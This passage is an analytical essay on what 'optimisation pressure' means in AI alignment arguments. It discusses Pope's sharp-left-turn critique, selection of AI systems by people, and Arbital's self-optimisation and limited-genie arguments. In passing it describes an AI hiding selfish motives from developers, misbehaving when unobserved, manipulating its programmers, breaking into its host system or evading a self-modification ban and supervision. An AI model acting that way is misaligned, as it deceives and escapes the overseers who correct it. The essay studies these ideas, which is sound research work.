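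The test is easy to apply to a sentence such as "training puts optimisation pressure on the model to please its users". With the neutral name, training applies G0034, which shifts the weights so that answers users rated highly become more likely. It follows that the model will give more answers of that kind to similar questions, but not that it wants to please anyone or will look for new ways to do so, although "pressure to please" makes both sound natural.

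In one of several replies under the post, a commenter pointed to an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that relies on the word "reward", and said it would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner thought that without the word it would be harder to justify singling out particular hypotheses about an AI's long-term goals. Both treated replacing the word as the way to test the argument, but they disagreed about whether it still held.

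Another commenter doubted that definitions help, because people who try to define "optimization pressure" usually produce something that doesn't match their own use of the term, even when the intuition behind it is sound. The commenter preferred to ask for a typical example and work through the argument with it. If somebody claims that unbounded optimisation leads to world takeover, and gives the example of an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, a listener can ask whether anything like current AI would "want" shoes in that way. mesaoptimizer, who largely agreed with Turner, added that vague terms can hold valuable information that would otherwise be lost. Someone else warned that replacing a vague term with a long, precise-looking one can give people a false sense of understanding.

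Those replies are good reasons to keep using the word in conversation. They are less convincing for written arguments, where the writer has to supply an example because the reader can't ask for one. The rubbish-collecting robot works as an example because it specifies the behaviour, the reward and the update. Turner's objection is much weaker against a claim that includes those details.

### Pope's objection to the evolutionary analogy

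Even if a single update resembles a round of selection, training as a whole may not resemble evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, criticises a common argument for expecting a "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who make this argument point out that evolution improved human ancestors slowly, but humans then developed far faster than evolution could have made them.

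Pope explains the human case by distinguishing learning within a lifetime from genetic evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and only a small change in the population's genes remains. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. Human culture let some of the learning survive. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 passed to the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

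AI developers put most of their computation into one long training run and keep the results, rather than deleting the network after billions of steps and keeping only a slight adjustment to the starting conditions. Pope therefore thinks AI training has no equivalent of culture that could suddenly produce an enormous gain. He also rejects the argument that human behaviour such as using contraception is evidence that an AI will abandon its training goals after release. He compares modern humans to a fresh training run, rather than to ancient humans placed in a new environment, because their brains are new and learned from different experiences.

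This makes "optimisation pressure" ambiguous when writers use it for both evolution and training. Natural selection filters genomes, each of which builds a brain that then learns. Gradient descent adjusts the learner itself, and is more like learning within a lifetime than the selection of genes. Hammond and colleagues' comparison with the development of one organism is consistent with Pope's view. The closest thing in AI to the selection of genes is a developer's choice of architecture and training settings, which usually involves far fewer rounds.

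*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope demands too much of an analogy. It argues that anyone would be less worried about AI if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, so what actually happened must count as some evidence. The response also questions why a learner inside an AI would need billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it, when being better at the relevant tasks might be enough. It compares AI systems that help with AI research, or that find their own training data, to humans teaching one another, which is the mechanism Pope used to explain the human case.

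A character in *The Standard Analogy*, another dialogue, defends the comparison differently, arguing that humans in their ancestral environment would have seemed good at maximising their number of descendants, so good behaviour during training may hide the same kind of failure. A reader replied that the other character should have asked how well this theory fits observations of real models.

The argument from an alternative history shows that "no evidence" is too strong, but not how much weight to give evolution. Pope's account of the mechanism is a good reason to give it less weight, although Pope overstates the contrast, since some other animals also learn skills from their elders. Neither side's case depends on whether gradient descent counts as selection, because the mathematical correspondence concerns single updates and Pope's objection concerns how the levels of learning fit together.

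### Selection by people

Developers, customers and regulators do choose among AI systems, and their choices act as a real filter. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute what follows from this, in response to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and therefore tend to become selfish. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents.

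Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these conditions, but reply that processes which meet them can differ greatly. In typical biological evolution, variation is undirected, changes are small and inheritance runs from parent to offspring. AI companies redesign systems in large leaps and copy ideas from competitors, and the people selecting know roughly what they want. They think a better comparison is domestication, in which humans control which animals reproduce. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. The dogs also met all three of Lewontin's conditions, so the conditions alone can't predict selfishness.

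Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domestication makes AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. The two also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous.

One reply to Boudry and Friederich's case is that competition could override what individual developers want, since companies that hand more control to AI may beat those that don't. They answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has far more uses and its designers understand much less about how it works. But breeders' ignorance of DNA did not make their selection blind. It did make accidents possible, such as crops that unexpectedly turned poisonous.

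Another reply is that a selfish AI might work out what its developers are looking for and hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. A Darwinian account would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it says little about training within one generation, and Boudry and Friederich set aside scenarios that don't involve natural selection. A breeder can select only on what can be observed. Tigers can be orange, which is conspicuous to humans, because their prey can't easily tell orange from green and so never selected against it. Developers who test only for good behaviour under observation may likewise fail to select against bad behaviour that occurs when the AI isn't observed.

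Boudry and Friederich's objection doesn't undermine the definition of pressure. Domestication has selection differentials, and the Illinois maize experiment is an example of domestication. They show that we can't infer a particular trait from strong selection unless someone has stated what the selectors keep.

### What "pressure" adds to the update rule

The update rule gives the next change in the weights exactly, but it doesn't directly show where thousands of updates will lead. "Pressure" is a useful word for the part of the change that persists from batch to batch. Suppose each batch moves a weight by 0.01 in a consistent direction and typically by 0.1 in a random direction. The consistent part is hard to see in a single update, but after 10,000 updates it has moved the weight by 100, while the random part has typically moved it by about 10. Knowing the consistent part is enough to predict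 the result without following each update, as in Haig's comparison with gas pressure.

In selection theory, the closest match to this quantity is the selection gradient. The selection gradient is a slope, and a single network has a slope even though it has no selection differential. It can also describe the pressure on a trait that is not itself a weight. If T is some measurable feature of the network's behaviour, such as the average length of its answers, one small update changes it by approximately

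−α ∇T · ∇L,

which means multiplying the two slopes for each weight, adding up the products and multiplying by −α.

For example, suppose a network has two weights and a learning rate of 0.01. Raising the first weight lowers the loss at a rate of 3 and lengthens the answers at a rate of 2. Raising the second lowers the loss at a rate of 4 and doesn't affect length. The update raises the weights by 0.03 and 0.04, so the answers become longer by 0.06, even though the loss doesn't measure length. There is pressure on length because the first weight affects both length and loss. If raising the second weight instead shortened the answers at a rate of 1.5, the two effects would cancel and there would be no pressure on length.

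The calculation shows that the slopes depend on the network's current weights. Two networks trained with the same loss on the same data can therefore be under different pressures, and the pressure on one network can reverse as it learns. A breeder's rule can also push a field of plants in different directions at different times, but the breeder can compare very different plants if they are growing in the field. Gradient descent responds only to the slope at the current weights, so a better design elsewhere does not affect training unless a downhill path leads to it.

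Second, "pressure towards honesty" is a claim about how honesty and loss change together in a particular network, though it can sound like a description of the loss. If honest and dishonest answers earn the same score on the training examples, the loss creates no pressure towards either. If the people who score the answers can't detect certain lies, the pressure may favour those lies, even though the developer asked the scorers to reward honesty.

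## Must a powerful agent have been under strong, general pressure?

Yudkowsky and alexei give two arguments on Arbital that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong, general optimisation pressures. The practical-routes argument is that the feasible ways of producing such an agent tend to involve this kind of pressure. The self-optimisation argument is that a powerful agent would apply this pressure to itself.

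Either argument alone would be enough to support the thesis, so the thesis is false only if both fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 40% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 16%. But the same cause could defeat both, for example if developers who avoid heavy optimisation are also careful enough to prevent self-improvement. If the self-optimisation argument has an 80% chance of failing when the practical routes argument fails, the chance that both fail is 32%.

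The arguments also apply at different times. The practical routes argument concerns how an agent becomes powerful enough to matter, while the self-optimisation argument concerns what it does afterwards. An agent could therefore have undergone little pressure when it first mattered and a great deal a year later. Anyone who uses the thesis to predict what the first powerful agent will be like at first has to rely mainly on the practical routes argument.

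### A known algorithm on a very large computer

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes the exception that Yudkowsky and alexei allow. In this scenario, the first AI able to change the course of history runs on algorithms that people understand and does not modify itself extensively. Its advantage might come simply from a very large cluster of computers. The page's example is an AI that solves protein folding and builds nanotechnology while its developers continuously monitor what it is working on.

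The known algorithms are meant to defeat practical routes, and the ban on self-modification is meant to defeat self-optimisation. The ban must also cover building other agents, because otherwise an AI could write a better program and have it do the work. Yudkowsky and alexei think self-optimisation is harder to defeat and seems to require more control over the AI's abilities or more corrigibility, meaning that the AI does not resist correction by its developers.

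People can't rewrite their brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently, so they built calculators. According to Arbital, an AI that thinks very differently from how it would prefer to think might find similar ways round a ban on self-modification, and even constant supervision could miss some of them. Nobody knows whether an AI under such a ban could be the first to reach a decisive level of ability, since that depends on how much self-modification adds and at what stage.

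It is unclear whether this scenario is an exception to the thesis or an example of it. Arbital's example uses algorithms "akin to deep learning", and developers who use large amounts of computing power for deep learning devote much of it to training, which alignment writers usually treat as a standard case of optimisation pressure. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also lists "human-crafted clever algorithms running on 10,000 GPUs" (the chips used for training) as a possible source of "sufficiently strong end-to-end optimization".

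A reply under the page on known algorithms grants that a network undergoing gradient descent could be described as improving itself, but says this does not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. This suggests that "highly optimised" could mean something like "changed beyond its makers' understanding", which is a different property from strong selection. Current language models are hard to classify by this definition, because their developers understand the training algorithm but know much less about what the trained weights compute.

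### The limited genie

The reader on Arbital doubted the practical-routes argument and offered a "Limited Genie", from the page on advanced agents, as a possible counterexample. That page no longer uses the name, but other pages explain the idea. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for an AI that follows orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that each order is limited in scope, so the AI can complete it with bounded effort. Bostrom contrasts a genie with a "sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own and would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A genie needs only enough power for its tasks, so its builders could in principle limit it to that.

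Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one such limit. This genie may understand materials and technology extremely well, but its builders prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list allows. It could still do things that matter on a large scale. According to Arbital's page on advanced agents, an AI that can predict protein structures, design proteins and develop nanotechnology has potentially decisive abilities, even if it is weak at everything else.

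A genie like this is a counterexample to the claim that the pressure must be general, but not to the claim that it must be strong. Its engineering skills would be far beyond anything that exists by default, and producing them would probably take very strong pressure on a few abilities.

Arbital's *Limited AGI* gives a reason to doubt that anyone could build it. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so its builders could not simply set the two abilities at different levels. In a breeder's terms, the abilities are correlated, and pressure on one raises the others. But the correlation is incomplete. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became very good at predicting protein structures by training on proteins alone, although that is only the first ability on Arbital's list.

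Another objection is that a safely limited AI might be too weak to matter. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* treats it as an open problem to find an AI limited enough to be much safer but still useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. The page considers an isolated AI that outputs only formal proofs. A checker reports whether each proof is valid and then discards it, so people learn only that a theorem is provable. It is hard to see how this would prevent a catastrophe. But the thesis also covers agents that could cause a catastrophe, and a narrow AI that designs weapons might be able to do that. The lack of a safe and useful proposal is therefore weak evidence that every relevant agent must be broad.

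How much the genie matters depends on numbers that nobody has. By "filtering" for powerful agents, Yudkowsky and alexei mean looking only at the powerful ones and asking about their history. Suppose developers build 1,000 AI systems and put 100 of them under strong pressure on many abilities. Half of those 100 become powerful. If one in 100 of the other 900 also becomes powerful, there are 50 broadly optimised powerful systems and nine others, so the thesis holds for about 85% of the powerful systems. If one in ten of the 900 does, there are 90 others, and the thesis holds for about 36%.

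### Why an agent might optimise itself

The reader guessed that self-optimisation relies on the idea of convergent instrumental goals, and Arbital's other pages support the guess. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* calls a strategy convergent if the best available plans for most goals include it. An AI that makes paperclips and one that makes diamonds have different goals, but both need matter and energy.

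The page sketches a way to make "most goals" precise. The goals are all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that can serve as a practical utility function. A strategy is convergent if, for at least 90% of these programs, the best plan anyone could find falls under that strategy. The 90% threshold is arbitrary. Nobody can survey all the programs, so claims of convergence remain judgements about what such a survey would find.

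Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists improving one's software and improving one's ability to improve software, though it adds that the second may not be worthwhile. An agent would not need a special drive to do either, just as travellers buy plane tickets to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying them. It would need to understand that it is a program and that a better program would achieve more of its goal. According to Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an agent that could not edit its own code might still break into the system it runs on, manipulate its programmers or build a new agent with the code it prefers.

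Self-optimisation of this kind can happen without a selective filter. An agent is filtering if it tests a thousand variants of itself and keeps the best, but if it works out a better algorithm by reasoning and installs it, there is only one candidate, so the selection differential is zero.

Convergence is also only a default. Arbital gives the example of an agent with bounded goals and a penalty for affecting the world, which would acquire no more resources than its task needed. A well-built genie would be this kind of agent, so a genie built without broad pressure might have little reason to apply such pressure to itself. Both arguments for the thesis would then fail.

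Even for an agent with unbounded goals, self-improvement has to be better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that it often may not be, because an AI able to improve itself would in principle have reason to fear more capable systems, including those that resulted from its own improvement. Salib takes most of his arguments from the literature on the risks AI poses to humans and applies them to an AI deciding whether to improve itself.

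Arbital's list of convergent strategies supports part of this case, since it also includes making sure that future AIs share one's goals. The two aims can conflict. Let q be the chance that an improved version keeps the original goal, and let m be how many times more of that goal it would then achieve. If a version with other goals would achieve none of it, improvement pays only when

q × m > 1.

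An AI that could double its effectiveness should improve itself only if the new version is more likely than not to keep its goal. If the gain is a hundredfold, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Salib's argument is stronger against small, risky improvements than against enormous ones. It is weaker still if a rival will build a more capable system anyway. Human developers have known the same arguments for years and have continued to build more capable AI, so a reason for fear does not guarantee restraint. Salib allows for this, claiming only that self-improvement is less likely than people generally assume.

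### AI systems that work on AI

A commenter on Arbital's page about known algorithms saw no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and AI systems that design and build other AI systems. The commenter argued that people already do AI research with powerful software tools, and that as the tools improve, human involvement will at some point stop helping.

Even when AI systems take over part of the research, the whole may not go much faster. Suppose they instantly finish tasks that used to take a quarter of the total time. People would still have to do the other three quarters at the old speed, so the research would go only about a third faster, well short of double the pace. Help with the remaining work would add to this.

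The use of AI in AI research is better evidence for the practical routes than for self-optimisation. When an AI does this work because people assign it, we learn little about whether an AI would improve itself to serve its own goals. But if AI systems increasingly build their successors, a powerful agent could be heavily optimised even if Salib is right and no AI wants to improve itself.

Developers train the most capable models on text about nearly every subject, and then on following instructions, programming, mathematics and using software. This also suggests that broad training is the practical way to produce a powerful agent. But the breadth may partly reflect what customers will pay for, so it doesn't prove that narrower training couldn't work.

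### The thesis under each reading

Yudkowsky put the probability of the thesis at 75%. One reader would have put it above 95%, because nobody is going to find a powerful agent at random, but admitted not knowing what "optimized" meant. The reader thought Arbital's exception looked like an example of the thesis, because known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's for finding the shortest route through a network, are already highly optimised.

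This reader was treating optimisation as a result, as Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power does, and that makes the thesis nearly true by definition. Suppose that only one in 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible programs is powerful enough to affect humanity's survival. Every such program then scores at least 1,000 bits, whether it came from evolution, training or a programmer with an unusually good idea. The exception disappears, but we can no longer learn anything from the thesis about how the agent came about.

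If pressure means effort, the thesis is an empirical claim about how much effort it takes to produce a powerful agent. Arbital's exception needs enormous computing power, so it counts as an exception only if that power goes into running the agent rather than producing it. For example, a chess program with handwritten rules can use a lot of computing power while it plays, although its programmer needed very little to write it.

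The thesis is also empirical if pressure means a selection differential or, for gradient descent, the slope that takes its place. It is plausible for agents that developers train, but false for an agent that someone designs from first principles without testing alternatives. Researchers would probably have selected the known algorithms in such a design from many earlier attempts, but they would have been selecting algorithms, not agents, much as the selection of genes differs from learning within a lifetime.

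The thesis becomes doubtful if the pressure must also have a steady direction. Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to produce answers that people or automatic tests rate highly, so the direction changes during training. A self-optimising agent is more likely to be under steady pressure, because Arbital also lists protecting one's goal from change as a convergent strategy. If the pressure must have a narrow target, and "narrow" means a small share of the possibilities, the thesis is again almost true by definition. If "narrow" means an intermediate value with a stopping point, the thesis is probably false, because neither developers nor self-improving agents have an obvious reason to stop at a particular level of ability.

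The thesis is most informative when it is about selection along many axes. That version is an empirical claim, and the limited genie shows what would refute it. The training of current language models supports it if the writer lists the abilities in question. For instance, broad training in programming and mathematics doesn't show that there was pressure on the ability to deceive people.

The thesis is harder to defend if the phrase means pressure towards being a general optimiser. If "powerful" means able to pursue many kinds of ends, a powerful agent is a general optimiser by definition, but it doesn't follow that it was selected for being one. The ability could be a by-product of training on a narrower task. The theorem linking general competence to a world model doesn't help either, because its premise is about what an agent can do, not how it gained that ability.
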